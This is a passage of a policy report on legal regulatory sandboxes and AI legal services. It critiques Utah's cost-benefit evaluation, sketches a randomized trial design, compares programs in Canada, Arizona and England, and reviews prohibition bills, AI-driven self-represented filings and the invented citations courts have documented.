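The number of clients may be wrong in the other direction. The court had already counted 24,000 clients in March 2023, when providers had delivered a little over 40,000 services. The evaluators took the same number from the report for July, by which time there had been 60,798 services. If the number of clients had grown in step with services, it would have been about 36,000, and the benefits based on it would be half as large again. (Both counts imply more services per client than in 2021. The nine harm-related complaints of January 2024 therefore probably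 came from 30,000 to 46,000 clients, and not from the 60,000 that the 2021 ratio suggested.)

The largest benefit is savings on legal fees. The evaluators assume that 18% to 20% of services went to people who would otherwise have paid a lawyer. They compare the average price of a Sandbox service, $162, with the $250 to $260 that a Utah lawyer charges for an hour.

They call it cautious to assume that the average service replaced one hour of a lawyer's work, because much legal work takes longer. But a "service" in the Sandbox's data could be a short answer or a complete will, and the published figures do not show which was typical. If the average service replaced 39 minutes, clients saved nothing, and the low estimate of the return drops from $1.17 to $0.41. If it replaced two hours, the low estimate rises to about $3.30.

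People with legal problems also bear indirect costs when they miss work, travel to court and pay for childcare. The evaluators assume that a client who avoided these costs saved between 0.05% and 0.10% of Utah's median household income. These amounts are believable guesses. The evaluators acknowledge that there is little data on the real amounts, but as a check, they point out that one eight-hour shift at the minimum wage pays $58, which is within their range.

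To allow for uncertainty, Cornett and Bednarz calculate the return twice, once with all the low figures and once with all the high ones. This makes the range too narrow. The time justices spent on the Sandbox has little to do with what clients saved on lawyers, so high costs could easily coincide with low benefits. Using their figures, that combination gives a return of $0.97, a small loss, and the opposite one gives $2.06.

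The calculation also leaves out harm. In the low estimate, benefits exceed costs by about $215,000, or $9 per client. If one client in 100 had lost $900 because of bad advice, those losses would cancel the gain, and the complaint record is much too weak to rule that out.

The evaluators consider any return above 1 promising at this stage, because new programs cost a lot to set up and take time to have an effect. That argument is weaker because the Sandbox did not keep growing. The court had cut it to 11 participants by April 2025, so the later years may have returned less per dollar.

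### What clients would have done otherwise

The most important assumption for interpreting the result is the share of clients who would otherwise have hired a lawyer. Cornett and Bednarz took this share from a 2021 national survey, in which people went to a lawyer with about 23% of their most serious legal problems. They reduced that figure by a tenth or a fifth because people are less likely to take smaller problems to a lawyer.

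A modest change in this share determines whether the Sandbox paid for itself. The low estimate falls to almost exactly $1.00 if the share was 14% instead of 18%, and rises to about $2 if it was 40%.

Sandbox clients may well have differed from the national average. They had already looked for legal help and found a provider, and many were small businesses, while the survey covered legal problems in people's daily lives. Both differences suggest that more of them would have hired a lawyer, which would raise the estimated return.

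But it would also mean that the Sandbox had done less for access to justice. Under this method, a program scores better when more of its clients could have paid a lawyer anyway. Suppose one provider gives a discount to people who would have gone to a law firm, and another helps only tenants who would otherwise have had nobody to help them. The method counts savings in legal fees for every client of the first provider. For the second, it counts only a little court time and at most $92 for some of the tenants, and it leaves out the benefit to a family of keeping its home.

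A related problem is that the evaluators assume everyone who would not have hired a lawyer would have represented themselves. Some would have asked a relative for advice or let the matter drop, taking up no court time. If a Sandbox provider helped such a person bring a case, the court had more work, but the calculation counts this as a saving. The person may have gained a great deal from bringing the case, but the method does not measure that gain.

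The true return could therefore be well below 1 or several times higher. The evaluators published every input and formula, so anyone can rerun the calculation with other assumptions, but the headline range deserves little weight as a finding. IAALS overstated it when announcing the results, writing that the analysis had found value from "increased access to legal help" and from broader effects of resolving legal problems better. The analysis lists both among the benefits it leaves out.

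### Whether the reform committee disagrees

In February 2026, the Rule 5.4 working group of the Utah Supreme Court Ad Hoc Committee on Regulatory Reform wrote that no alternative business structure had yet shown a measurable impact on access to justice. The group thought this was probably one reason the court had moved away from such companies.

This does not contradict the economic estimate. The working group was writing about access and about companies with nonlawyer owners. The evaluators combined all kinds of providers, including trained nonlawyers and software, and their largest benefit is money saved by people who would have had a lawyer anyway, which a program can achieve without bringing help to anyone new.

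The working group's statement also does not mean that these companies had no effect. Demonstrating one would have required finding out how many of their clients would otherwise have gone without help, and the court did not collect that information. Nick Stiles, the court administrator who co-chairs the committee, explained in IAALS's announcement that the court gathers data to regulate, not to study effects on access to justice. With such data, the working group would have found no measurable impact whether or not there was one.

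Despite the missing evidence, the group's list of potential recommendations includes relaxing the ban to let nonlawyers own up to 49% of a legal services organization, if the purpose is to expand access.

### What a comparison group would add

A comparison group would replace the evaluators' assumptions about what clients would have done with observations of what similar people actually did.

Comparing Sandbox clients with everyone else in court is not enough to show that a service helped them. A tenant who searches for help on the day she gets an eviction notice is probably also more likely to meet her deadlines and attend her hearing, so she might do better than other tenants even if the help was worthless. Random assignment removes this problem because chance decides who is offered the service. With enough people, the two groups start out alike, even in ways that nobody has measured.

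Utah's evaluation includes no such trial. Cornett and Bednarz worked from activity reports, the company survey, interviews and documents, and the court did not propose an experiment in its letters of 2023 and 2024. This was a missed opportunity, because a sandbox has real clients with real cases, which are otherwise hard for researchers to get. An experiment with volunteers and invented legal problems can show whether an AI tool leads to better answers, but not whether a tenant keeps her home, which also depends on whether she understands the answer, files it on time and persuades a judge.

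For the tenant chatbot, a trial could work like this:

1. Utah's courts already run an online self-help center for people without lawyers. Its staff ask tenants who have received an eviction notice whether they will take part in a study.
2. A computer randomly gives half of them access to the chatbot in addition to the center's usual information. The other half get the usual information only.
3. Researchers follow both groups in the court's records. They check who answered on time, who lost by default and who had to move out.
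4. They compare everyone who was offered the chatbot with everyone who was not, including tenants who never opened it. If they counted only the tenants who used it, the more organized tenants would again make the chatbot look better than it is.

Court records would also show how users' cases ended, which an AI company rarely learns. Such research already has a legal route, because the Utah Supreme Court's *Rule 11-705* (2024) lets the court share providers' nonpublic data with outside researchers who sign an agreement.

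### How many people a trial would need

Suppose that 5% of tenants suffer a serious and avoidable loss with the usual information, and that the chatbot reduces this to 3%. Researchers normally want an 80% chance of detecting a difference if it exists, and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm if it does not. For two rates p₁ and p₂, the number of people needed in each group is then approximately:

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

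With rates of 5% and 3%, this is 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.0291) ÷ 0.0004, or about 1,500 people per group. The total would be 3,000, an eighth of the clients the Sandbox had served by March 2023. Only half of the 3,000 would have to be offered the new service.

The number depends heavily on how common the bad outcome is and how much the service changes it:

| Bad outcomes with usual help | Bad outcomes with the new service | People needed in each group |
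|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20% | 290 |
| 5% | 3% | 1,500 |
| 5% | 4% | 6,700 |
| 0.2% | 0.1% | 23,500 |

A relatively small trial could detect a large effect on a common problem, such as losing by default. In the third row, only half of the tenants offered the chatbot open it, so a fall from 5% to 3% among its users becomes a fall from 5% to 4% across the whole group, and the trial has to be more than four times as large. No trial of a realistic size could detect rare disasters, so a regulator would still need audits and monitoring to find them.

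A trial could also compare the chatbot with lawyers, which would be directly relevant to the court's principle of judging risk against the help already available. If both had a 5% rate of bad outcomes, the trial would need about 1,900 people per group to show that the chatbot's rate was no more than two percentage points higher.

Utah's total volume was large enough for a trial, but it was spread across dozens of companies and many areas of law. A trial needs enough clients using one service for one kind of problem, and the Sandbox may never have had enough in housing. Its busiest providers, which handled business and military matters, probably did. A trial would be harder now because so few participants remain.

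### Ethical and practical obstacles

Legal aid groups already turn away about half of the eligible people who come to them, and a lottery is at least as fair a way to choose whom to help as the order in which people call. For human services, this is a good answer to the objection that a trial withholds help from people in trouble.

That answer is weaker for software, which can serve one more tenant at almost no cost. The justification has to be that nobody yet knows whether the chatbot helps. Everyone in the trial keeps the help that exists now, and those without the chatbot avoid its mistakes if it turns out to be bad. The researchers should stop the trial and offer the chatbot to everyone once the results are clearly good, or withdraw it if they are clearly harmful.

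A court would also be arranging help for one side in cases that its own judges will decide, so landlords could reasonably complain. An outside research group could run the assignment without telling the judges who was in which group, though the court would still have chosen to help tenants. Researchers should also measure outcomes for landlords, because a chatbot that helps tenants win more cases by raising false defenses would look good if only tenants' results were counted.

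Some practical problems are specific to AI:

- **Updates.** An eviction case may take weeks and a custody case more than a year, while a company may replace its language model several times a year. The results could describe a version that no longer exists. Researchers would have to record which version each person used, and the regulator would have to decide which changes call for a new trial.
- **Other chatbots.** Tenants in the comparison group can ask a general chatbot at home. The trial would then measure how much the supervised service adds to what people already use. This is a useful thing for a regulator to know, but the difference will probably be smaller and need a larger trial.
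- **Incentives.** A company that already has permission to operate gains little from a test that might show its product does not work. The regulator would probably have to make participation a condition of wider authorization.

The regulator could also build random assignment into a gradual launch by opening the chatbot in a few randomly chosen counties and adding others every few months. The counties still waiting would serve as the comparison group. Every county would eventually get the service if it proved safe, and few people would be exposed to an early mistake. But tenants in one county share the same judges and landlords, so a trial by county needs more people than one that assigns tenants individually. Utah also has only 29 counties, and a few of them contain most of its population.

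## What the records of Canada, Arizona and England add

Utah's Sandbox drew mostly law firms with unusual owners, and no software provider opened there without lawyers. One program cannot show whether this outcome is typical of sandboxes or resulted from choices Utah's court made. Other regulators chose differently. Ontario admitted only technology-based services, British Columbia admitted individuals as well as companies, Arizona skipped the trial and issued permanent licenses, and England authorized an AI law firm under its ordinary rules.

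### Ontario's sandbox for technology

The Law Society of Ontario regulates the province's lawyers and paralegals. Its governing board, Convocation, approved a five-year pilot called Access to Innovation (A2I) in April 2021, and the program opened that November. Anyone may apply, with or without a law license, but the service must reach clients through technology. Unlike in Utah, a law firm that only wanted to share its profits with an investor would not qualify.

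The Law Society of Ontario's *How to apply* lists the entry requirements. A provider must show that its product is fit for its purpose, secure against intruders and compliant with privacy law. It must offer fair terms, advertise honestly, have a way of handling complaints, and carry insurance against general liability, professional errors and cyber incidents. The law society first gives feedback on the idea, then evaluates the product in depth, and finally tries out the finished version itself.

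Utah requires an assessment before launch only at the high innovation level, and no provider at that level ever launched. Ontario requires a trial run for every provider. This suits software well, but the trial takes place only once, so it cannot reveal errors that appear after an update.

The law society planned to guard against four harms, which Slaw's *Regulatory Innovation With a Legal Tech Sandbox*, a 2021 column in a Canadian online legal magazine, describes:

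- Clients fail to use their legal rights because of ignorance, error or poor service.
- They buy services that are unnecessary or wrong for them.
- Their confidential data leaks or the provider sells it.
- They cannot get compensation from a provider that let them down.

Two of Ontario's four harms, lost rights and unnecessary purchases, are also on Utah's list. The two Ontario added, which concern data and compensation, make sense for young technology companies that hold a lot of personal information and may not have much money. But Ontario left out the clearest harm on Utah's list, an inaccurate or inappropriate legal result. A badly drafted will is the obvious danger in the services Ontario went on to approve, and none of its four descriptions fits that harm well.

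Participants normally operate for two years under an agreement that covers data collection, reporting and audits. A council of volunteers from law, technology, academia and other regulated industries reviews applications and helps monitor outcomes, according to the Law Society of Ontario's *A2I team* page. IAALS's *Utah Sandbox Inspires Similar Regulatory Initiatives in Canada and other States* reports that each participant runs its own complaints process, which the law society evaluates. The law society can suspend or revoke an approval if serious problems arise. As in Utah, the regulator therefore depends heavily on companies to report their own problems.

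The Law Society of Ontario took a year to approve its first participant. In November 2022, *Law Society's Access to Innovation project approves Willful as first participant* (2022) announced that Willful could operate for two years. Willful asks users about their circumstances and produces a will and power of attorney.

Other providers joined slowly. The Law Society of Ontario's *Participating providers* page describes eight, four of which deal with wills and estates. The other four help people incorporate a company, draft a shareholder agreement, check immigration forms for errors, or complete a home purchase. Deeded (2024), another company that handles home purchases, joined in September 2024. IAALS later counted 11 participants and 26 applications under review.

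Lawyers do the legal work at some of these companies. Doormat, the first of the home-purchase services, promises customers that one of its lawyers handles every transaction, and eState Planner sells software to lawyers and other advisers. But the law society's descriptions of Willful and LegalWills don't mention a lawyer checking the finished documents. If no lawyer does, Ontario has supervised software that prepares a person's legal documents on its own, a kind of service that never operated in Utah's sandbox. Utah's failure to attract one would then not be an inevitable result of using a sandbox.

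These products are still very different from the tenant chatbot. They turn answers to set questions into standard documents, usually with no opponent and no court deadline. None of the participants that the law society describes advises people on evictions, debt or custody.

Many of them were also in business before they applied. Willful wrote in its approval announcement that over 100,000 Canadians had already used it for estate planning. LegalWills (2023) called itself Canada's first dedicated online platform for wills. For companies like these, supervision came after open release, so the regulator could not limit the risk to the first users. This may be a more realistic model for AI services that already have many users, but it lacks the main advantage of a staged launch.

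### What Ontario published and what it decided

In *Law Society to launch innovative technological legal services pilot project* (2021), the Law Society of Ontario promised quarterly newsletters and annual reports to Convocation. Its *News and reports* page, whose newest entry dates from January 2024, lists one newsletter and one update report. The update came out in June 2022, five months before the first approval, so it could not include results from clients. The law society has since reported participant numbers, but there is no public count of complaints, clients or services to compare with Utah's.

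Willful's two-year approval ended in November 2024, but it presumably carried on, since approvals are renewable. The Law Society of Ontario's *Technology Task Force* page says that participants who meet expectations "can receive permits" to continue permanently, but the policy for this was still unwritten two years after Willful's term ended.

*LSO Convocation greenlights 2027 budget, innovation program extension* (Jacqueline So, 2026) reports that Convocation extended A2I for another five years on November 26, 2026. Convocation also told its futures committee to draft a policy that would let participants keep operating after two supervised years. The committee will also consider how to regulate direct-to-consumer legal services in the long term, probably through changes to by-laws and legislation, and should produce a workplan in spring 2027. There is no sign that any participant has a permanent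 permit yet. The extension suggests that the law society saw no serious problem, but after five years of supervision it had not decided what should come next.

Slaw's columnist had predicted this difficulty in 2021, warning that entrepreneurs might turn to other industries if a safe service could still lose its permission after two years. The columnist preferred Utah's approach because the state's court had promised that harmless providers could continue, but the court withdrew that promise in 2022.

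### Whether Ontario was extending its reach

Chris Bentley, who ran a legal innovation center at Ryerson University in Toronto, opposed the sandbox from the start. In Law Times' *Law Society of Ontario to vote on regulatory sandbox pilot*, he said the law society should "get out of the way". In CBA National's *Law Society of Ontario approves regulatory sandbox for legal tech*, he predicted the program would discourage innovation and investment. He also thought the program was unfair to lawyers, who could not take outside investors but would have to compete with technology companies that could. One member of Convocation argued that regulating innovation was the best way to kill it.

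Slaw replied that the law already banned these companies from serving the public, so a sandbox could only loosen the rules. Ontario defines legal services very broadly, as applying legal principles and judgment to a person's circumstances or objectives. The Law Society of Ontario also maintains that providers of direct-to-consumer legal technology are breaking the rules, even if some do not know it.

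The reply is less decisive than it sounds, because Slaw also found it unclear whether existing tools fell under that definition. A 2019 review had counted 88 tools operating in Canada for public use. A company that had sold wills online for years without trouble gained little new freedom from A2I and took on reporting duties and insurance requirements. Bentley was right that supervision would reach tools that had in practice escaped it.

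That does not make the extension a mistake. Jordan Furlong, a legal analyst, pointed out in CBA National that the law society could not prosecute every provider, ignore them all, or approve them all without checks. Customers of an unregulated service also have no assurance that it is competent or insured. Some Ontario estate lawyers had the opposite worry from Bentley's. In *Brown Bag Lunch*, a summary of one of their meetings, Kennedy (2023) records that many were concerned about Willful and wanted to know what the bar association would do.

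A company that had managed to avoid supervision would probably volunteer for it partly to advertise the approval. LegalWills called its approval a testament to its dedication to protecting clients, and ClearEstate (2024) presented its own as proof of "dedication to client safety". Utah's court withdrew its badge because companies were using it in much the same way. Official approval can attract software companies that do not fear prosecution, but clients may take it as proof of quality, which the regulator has not measured.

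Bentley's complaint about investors also reflects a real difference between Ontario and Utah. Ontario relaxed the licensing rule for technology companies but not the ownership rule for law firms. Utah offered waivers of both, and most of its applicants sought the ownership waiver.

### British Columbia and the Prairie provinces

British Columbia opened its sandbox in late 2020, almost a year before Ontario. By March 8, 2021, it had received more than 30 applications, approved five and rejected one, according to Slaw. The Law Society of British Columbia had soon approved six proposals, including one from Willful, whose product got permission there more than a year before it did in Ontario.

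Some of the other early proposals relied on people rather than software. Dementia Justice Canada offered guidance and advocacy to people with dementia who faced criminal proceedings without a lawyer. Mayette Ostonal offered legal coaching, edited clients' documents and helped them research how much they could claim in damages. A mistake in this work could do more harm than a mistake in many of the transactions that Ontario supervises.

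IAALS later counted 56 participants in British Columbia, five times as many as in Ontario, which has nearly three times the population. The provinces' rules explain this better than their markets do, since British Columbia emphasized paralegals and did not require technology. The contrast also weakens the argument that Utah was too small to attract AI companies. Ontario has more than four times as many people as Utah and a strong legal technology industry, yet it has few participants, mostly form-based services.

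Alberta's sandbox, which opened in February 2022, had 11 participants by IAALS's count. Any kind of company can deliver the service, but a lawyer must be involved, even when technology gives the advice. Participants usually operate for two years and send the law society periodic reports on problems, consumer feedback and general observations. Utah required providers to send a record of every service, from which an analyst can calculate a rate. General observations are easier for a small company to write but much less useful as evidence.

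Manitoba started a pilot in 2024. Its participants include organizations that serve refugees, help with landlord-tenant disputes, and offer mediation to families who do not qualify for legal aid. These services are closer to the needs reformers usually cite than the wills and home purchases handled in Ontario.

IAALS gives participant numbers for the Canadian programs and describes their services, but it does not report how many clients the providers served, what happened to those clients or how many complained. It concludes that the programs have shown that sandboxes can ease the shortage of legal help, which goes well beyond this evidence.

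Saskatchewan got furthest in turning a trial into permanent rules. Its law society ran a four-year pilot of limited licenses for people who are not lawyers. *Law Society of Saskatchewan annual report details limited licensing, public complaints portal* (Davidson, 2026) reports that the society approved 38 licenses, whose holders served 9,165 clients, or about 240 per license. The provincial government then amended the law to allow such licenses permanently. Ontario has found a permanent route harder to design, and one reason may be that a system built around individual licenses suits human advisers, like those in Saskatchewan's pilot, better than software providers.

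### Washington's plan to test reforms

Washington State's Practice of Law Board, which advises the state's supreme court, began by copying Utah. It published a plan for a sandbox in June 2021 and a revised plan for a "lab" in February 2022. It changed the name partly because some justices seemed to find "lab" more serious. Meanwhile, its members came to think the larger problem was how courts change their rules.

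*A Framework for Data-Driven Legal Regulatory Reform* (Cherry, 2024) discusses the board's framework. Michael Cherry, a former chair of the board, describes a system in which courts adopt reforms slowly and then rarely check whether they worked. Washington's lawyers, for example, had argued since at least 1986 about whether malpractice insurance should be compulsory. In 2021, the court instead required uninsured lawyers to tell their clients they had no coverage. Nobody has since studied whether more lawyers bought insurance.

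Under the framework, a proposed reform is a hypothesis. Its supporters must state the effect they expect, design a study and collect data in a controlled setting before the court decides whether to change the rule for everyone. They can revise the hypothesis and test it again. The amount of supervision depends on the risk and how much data the study needs. Some core duties, such as competence, confidentiality and the protection of clients' money, should change only after the closest scrutiny, if at all.

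This is a better starting point than Utah's, where the court opened the program first and found out later which data it lacked. But the framework is vague about what would count as proof. Cherry suggests using proxies and correlations because data on legal services are scarce, but without a comparison group these cannot show that a service helped. His sample hypothesis, that consumers "would benefit" from a change to the consumer protection law, also needs a definition of benefit.

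According to its own records, the board receives 20 to 25 allegations of unauthorized practice a year and forwards about half to prosecutors and other agencies. It also sees a significant number of online services offering to help with divorce, immigration and minor criminal charges. It wants better data because it does not know how many Washingtonians use these services or whether anyone is harmed.

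In September 2024, the board and the state bar asked the court to approve a pilot in which companies and nonprofits could offer legal services under monitoring. The court approved it in December, but the program was still under development in August 2025, so Washington has produced a research design but no results so far.

### Arizona's permanent licenses

Arizona's supreme court decided that the ban on nonlawyer ownership was an economic restriction rather than an ethical rule, so it repealed the ban outright. A company with nonlawyer owners, called an alternative business structure (ABS), applies for a license without having to go through a trial. Each ABS must have a compliance lawyer, an Arizona lawyer responsible for making sure the company and its staff follow the professional rules.

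A compliance lawyer is present every day and can stop a bad practice before clients complain, which an occasional audit cannot do. But the company pays that lawyer's salary and may not welcome objections to a profitable practice. Utah's auditors are independent of the company, but they have seen very few files.

Arizona's program had grown to 136 licensed businesses by April 2025, while Utah's shrank. Permanent licenses probably helped Arizona, because investors can plan around a license that does not end with a pilot. But the difference does not measure the effect of a sandbox, since Utah's court deliberately removed participants. The two programs were also not independent, as Stanford Law School reports that developments in Arizona helped persuade Utah to restrict whom its participants could serve.

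ABS firms had become more concentrated in personal injury and mass litigation, and private equity and companies that finance lawsuits had increased their ownership. Critics compare this with private equity's effect on health care. Arizona treats ABS firms like any other law firm and does not limit their areas of work. Utah could redirect its program toward people without access to lawyers because it had granted only temporary permission. That flexibility helps the regulator but is a drawback for companies in the trial.

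In their summary of *Legal Innovation After Reform*, Stanford's researchers judge that consumer harm "remains minimal" across both states. The summary gives no complaint or disciplinary totals for Arizona. Even with a complete list of disciplinary cases, calculating a rate of harm would require the number of clients served.

Arizona's licenses provide almost no evidence about software that works without lawyers, because they waive only the ownership rule. They do help explain Utah's mix of providers. Many businesses apply when a regulator allows nonlawyer ownership, whether through a sandbox or a permanent license.

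### An AI law firm under England's ordinary rules

England and Wales opened law firms to outside owners more than a decade ago, also through licensing. Furlong told CBA National that the disasters opponents had predicted never happened, although complaints about access to justice persist. English law restricts fewer activities than American law. A company can give general legal advice without a license but needs authorization to conduct litigation.

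Garfield.AI does work of that restricted kind. It helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court, from the first letter to the preparation for trial. In May 2025, the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates most law firms in England and Wales, announced that it had authorized Garfield.AI, which it called the first law firm to provide its services through AI.

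The regulator checked how the firm would review the quality of its work, protect confidential information, avoid conflicts of interest and deal with invented facts or sources. It also said that the AI may not suggest case law, because language models are prone to inventing it, and that the AI needs the client's approval before it takes a step. Named solicitors are accountable for everything the AI produces, and the firm must carry the same insurance as any other. Philip Young, the solicitor who co-founded the firm, said at the launch that he was checking every output and planned to check only samples later.

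Several of these measures resemble a supervised trial. The service is narrow, the amounts at stake are small, a person checks everything at first, and the regulator promised to monitor the firm closely. The legal position is different, though. Garfield has an ordinary authorization that does not depend on a pilot continuing. Clients who are individuals or very small businesses can also complain to the Legal Ombudsman, which can order the firm to pay compensation. Utah's regulator does not help clients resolve complaints.

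Garfield's authorization shows that a regulator can admit an AI service without waiving its rules, as long as a lawyer is answerable for the work. It does not yet show how well the service performs. The regulator announced no requirement to publish error rates, the share of debts recovered or the effect on the people Garfield's clients pursue. That effect matters because many defendants in debt cases have no lawyer, and a cheap AI service could lead to claims against far more of them.

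### The programs side by side

In every program, the mix of providers depended on what the regulator offered. Arizona attracted businesses with outside owners by allowing outside ownership, Ontario attracted online services by permitting technology, and British Columbia attracted individual advisers by focusing on paralegals. Utah offered almost everything, and most applicants chose the waiver that lawyers needed most. A regulator that wants to learn about AI would therefore do better to limit its program to AI than to open it to every new kind of legal business.

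The participants described in these programs also either involve lawyers or handle simple documents. None is an AI system that advises people in contested cases without a lawyer responsible for its work.

The sandboxes in Utah and Ontario also lack a settled exit route. A lack of legal power cannot be the only cause, because Utah's court could have changed its own rules, though Ontario may need new legislation. The choice of which body runs the program cannot be the cause either. Slaw's columnist had hoped that Utah's separate regulator would avoid the conflict of interest in having lawyers oversee their competitors, but the court moved that regulator into the state bar in 2023.

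No one can rank the programs by safety. Utah published the number of services and the number of harm-related complaints, so its record, despite its gaps, is the only one from which anyone can calculate even a complaint rate. Saskatchewan's figures include clients but not complaints, and the available totals for Ontario, British Columbia, Alberta and Arizona count only providers.

| Place | Who may enter | What providers report | Who checks quality | What is public | How a provider graduates |
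|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah | Firms with nonlawyer owners, nonlawyer advisers, software | A record of every service | Independent lawyers, for a few providers | Service and complaint totals to January 2024, limited figures since | No route yet; the pilot ends in August 2027 |
| Ontario | Technology services only | Data set by agreement with the law society | The law society before launch, then a volunteer council | Participants and occasional updates | Policy still to be drafted |
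| British Columbia | Individuals and organizations, with or without technology | Monthly monitoring data | The law society | Participants and their services | Unclear |
| Alberta | Any company, if a lawyer is involved | General periodic reports | The lawyer involved and the law society | Participants and their services | Unclear after about two years |
| Arizona | Firms with nonlawyer owners; lawyers still do the legal work | Ownership and compliance details for the license | The firm's compliance lawyer | Licensed firms | Not needed; licensed from the start |
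| England (Garfield.AI) | Any firm that meets the ordinary rules | Serious breaches, as for any law firm | The firm's own solicitors | Authorization and formal sanctions | Not needed; authorized from the start |

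## What happened where AI legal help was prohibited, released or conditionally exempted

People mostly get AI legal help outside any sandbox. Someone with an eviction notice can ask ChatGPT what to do, but no legal regulator has approved it for that purpose or records whether its answer was right. Whether a supervised trial would be better depends partly on the results of prohibition, open release, and the exemptions a few states have written for legal software.

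### Prohibition in practice

*Prosecutorial Guidance and Non-Prosecution Policies* (Bednarz, Byram and colleagues, 2026), a guide for regulators, confirms that the ban on the unauthorized practice of law (UPL) is rarely enforced and that enforcement often starts with a report from a lawyer. In most states UPL is both a civil and a criminal offense. The state supreme court usually leaves enforcement to bar committees, disciplinary agencies or a mixture of officials, so a company that wants to serve several states has no single office to ask what it may do.

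Bar associations have closed services when they pursued enforcement. Research by the law professors Nora Freeman Engstrom and James Stone, cited in the guide, found that bar associations used UPL cases during the Depression to drive automobile clubs out of legal services. The clubs were handling tens of thousands of claims a year for ordinary people, with no documented harm. Their clients may have failed to notice bad advice, as the Sandbox's clients may have. The lack of evidence of harm therefore does not prove the clubs were safe, but it was also a poor reason to shut them down.

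Today the ban works mainly as a threat, and legal aid groups are among those it deters. Lucian Pera, a Tennessee lawyer who advises on legal ethics, told the ABA Journal that uncertainty puts a "very, very serious chill" on developers. Most of the evidence for this effect comes from people who want the rules changed, and nobody can count the tools that were never built. The effect is also far from total, since Bednarz and colleagues list about a dozen tools already in use, including chatbots from Legal Aid of North Carolina and Nevada's courts.

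The threat may harm the design of tools more than it reduces their number. UPL rules discourage tools from using the facts of a person's case, but tools that do so seem more useful than those that give only general information, so a cautious provider may end up with a weaker product. The Los Angeles Superior Court found that use of its traffic assistant more than tripled after a redesign let the tool look up a driver's citation and offer matching options, although higher use does not prove that drivers got better results. A family law chatbot that could not see the facts of a case was only 60% accurate, which was too unreliable to deploy.

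The ban restrains careful providers more than the ones whose mistakes would reach the most people. A legal aid group with a small budget and a reputation to protect has to take the risk of a lawsuit seriously, while a large AI company can afford to defend itself, and its chatbot will answer tenants' questions anyway.

### New York's chatbot bill

New York legislators have proposed a more direct prohibition. As of March 2026, Senate Bill 7263 would have barred chatbots from giving "any substantive response, information, or advice" that licensing laws reserve for professionals, according to the law firm Dechert. Users could have sued the company behind the chatbot for their losses. Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors* says that telling users they were talking to a machine would not have protected the company.

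Sateesh Nori, who works on access to justice in New York, told the Utah court's reform committee in May that the New York bill could shut down two of his organization's tools. Roxanne helps tenants with poor housing conditions, and Depositron helps them recover security deposits. Tenants who lost these tools could still turn to a general chatbot whose maker ignored the law or did a poor job of blocking legal questions. Bloomberg Law's *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) accepted that chatbots posing as lawyers were a real problem but objected that the bill covered far more than impersonation.

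The senators then narrowed the bill. As amended, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) would forbid a company from knowingly letting its chatbot impersonate a lawyer or another licensed professional in a way that would be illegal for a person. Only the attorney general could enforce this, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day. A housing tool that never poses as a lawyer would probably still be allowed, although the bill does not define "impersonate".

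The amendment would remove users' right to sue and instead require the attorney general to run a website for complaints about violations. The website would at least collect reports about chatbots in one place, but clients who cannot recognize bad advice would not report it there either.

The bill does not seem to have become law. It is not listed in Route Fifty's *It was a pretty good year for regulating AI in New York* (2026), a June roundup of AI bills that had passed both chambers, and the Utah committee's August draft describes it as still in the legislative process.

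### Chatbots in federal court

The best evidence on open release comes from courts, which keep records whether or not AI companies do. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) studied more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. The share in which people represented themselves had long been about 11% and reached 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. *The New Pro Se*, a separate study of about 2.8 million filings, finds almost the same rise among plaintiffs, from 11.33% before generative AI to 16.94% after. The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork* reports 41,490 self-represented filings in 2025, nearly double the earlier average.

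Timing alone would not show that AI caused the increase, but Shah and Levy have two further pieces of evidence. The growth is concentrated in types of cases that use formulaic documents, which language models write easily. They also ran a random sample of 1,600 complaints from 2019 to 2026 through a detector of AI-written text. The share it flagged rose from essentially zero before the technology spread to more than 18% in 2026, according to their abstract, reprinted in Reason's *Apparent Surge in Self-Represented Litigation Using AI*. The early figure suggests that the detector rarely mistakes human writing for AI. It could still miss AI text that people edited heavily, and it cannot identify someone who asked a chatbot for advice and then wrote the complaint alone, so the real share of people who used AI is probably higher.

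More lawsuits could mean that people who once gave up are now enforcing their rights, or that more people are bringing hopeless cases. A Google engineering manager who sued with his son over alleged discrimination told Law360 Pulse that AI was "a game changer" for someone who speaks English as a second language and has no legal training. He has had some early success. But the article, *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, reports that scholars see no matching rise in victories. The number of cases has grown so much that more people could be winning overall even if the success rate is flat or lower. Many more would also be losing, and some of them might have been better off not suing.

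Part of the burden falls on other people. Shah and Levy found that self-represented cases were not ending faster, and that the docket entries these cases generated in their first 180 days rose 158% in the average court from the years before AI to 2025. Defendants have to answer these filings and other litigants wait for the same judges, but complaints from a service's own clients would not reveal these effects.

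### Invented citations

Language models sometimes invent court decisions, and judges who catch one often say so in a ruling. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of these rulings. By October 10, 2026, it listed 2,184 cases worldwide, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a legal technology company. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reported an earlier count of 712, about 90% of them from 2025.

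Lawyers also file invented cases. Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026) counts 14 US decisions involving a lawyer in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October. These 582 decisions are about 39% of the 1,492, and most of the remaining roughly 900 presumably involve people representing themselves. A lawyer's involvement in an AI service therefore protects clients only if the lawyer checks the work.

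Users bear the consequences when AI software generates fabricated material. By early 2026, at least 24 self-represented people in the United States had been fined as a result, according to Bloomberg Law's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher quoted in Willison (2025), called it "a scandal that so many have been betrayed" by tools they use because they cannot afford a lawyer.

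These counts reveal little about how often AI legal help goes wrong. If 18% of the 41,490 self-represented federal filings of 2025 contained AI text, that would be about 7,500 cases in one year in the federal courts alone. The 900 or so decisions come from all American courts over more than three years. Courts have thus documented invented material in a small fraction of the cases that involved AI, but the true error rate could be far higher, for several reasons:

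- A case enters the database only if someone notices the false citation and a judge writes about it. Pfefferkorn warned in her own analysis for Stanford CIS (2025) that her sample from the database was not comprehensive and went out of date almost immediately.
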